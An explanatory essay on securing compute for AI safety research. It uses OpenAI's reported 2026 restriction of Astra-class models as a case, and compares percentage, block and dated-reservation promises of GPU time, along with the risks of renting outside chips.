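OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20 of that year, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Until August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

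On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

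Researchers therefore found other uses for most of the chips within a week. A safety team that needed a month to design an experiment would have been too late, unless the company had set the chips aside. An organisation could keep a list of approved safety experiments ready to start at full size. It would also need a rule giving them priority for compute that a restriction frees up.

Competition for chips may also increase as AI agents do more of the preparation for experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though its available compute had also grown substantially. Fortune (2026) adds that the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If staff time no longer limits how many experiments five teams can prepare, they will have more than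 five proposals for the same 100 units.

### A percentage, a block or a date

A company can promise a team a percentage of its compute, a guaranteed block of GPU-hours, or a reservation for a number of chips from a set date. The table compares these promises for B in an organisation with 100 units a quarter, assuming B's experiment must finish within 90 days of starting.

| Promise | What B receives | Outcome |
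|---|---|---|
| 15% of compute for a year | 15 units a quarter, 60 in total | No result |
| A guaranteed block | 50 units at some point in the year | One result, but B can't plan when |
| A dated reservation | About 230 chips for 90 days from April 1 | One result by the end of June |

The percentage uses the most compute and is the only promise under which B gets nothing. It works better for a team with many small experiments, which can use whatever arrives and benefits as the company grows. Even then, the company has to define what the percentage applies to, how often the team receives its share, and whether monitoring counts. It should also report each quarter how many GPU-hours it delivered, so the team doesn't have to wait four years to find out whether the company kept its promise.

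A block guarantees B enough compute, but the company could keep postponing it until the model B wants to study is obsolete. A reservation fixes this by setting a date, such as April 1. People planning a large training run can see months ahead whether it conflicts with the reservation, and everyone can tell on April 1 whether B has received the chips. But B may not be ready by then.

A senior executive can still override any of these promises, so the company also needs a rule for interruptions. Canceling B's run before it starts frees 50 units and loses 54 points, or 1.08 points per unit freed. Canceling after B has used 40 units, if the run can't resume later, frees only ten units and loses the same 54 points, or 5.4 per unit freed. Leaders should be free to move a reservation well before its date, but should need a much stronger reason to stop an experiment that is nearly finished. If B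 can resume from a saved copy, the company can limit the loss by setting a restart date when it interrupts the run.

A safety team could better protect its compute by renting its own chips. Dai, who left Google to found a startup, told the Los Angeles Times that founders who pay for a year of compute know they will get it: "No one's going to take it away from you." Renting chips for B's experiment would cost about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

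Outside suppliers can also fail to deliver promised compute. Arcee had a commitment for computing capacity, but the deal collapsed when the supplier's data centre was delayed, according to Hindustan Times. Another startup needed 120 GPUs for two months, or about 17 units, and couldn't find a suitable contract. Providers now often require contracts of several years, with up to 30% of the cost upfront. Renting also may not help a team that studies unreleased models, since a company that restricts a model like Astra to its most secure environments is unlikely to let researchers run it on someone else's chips.
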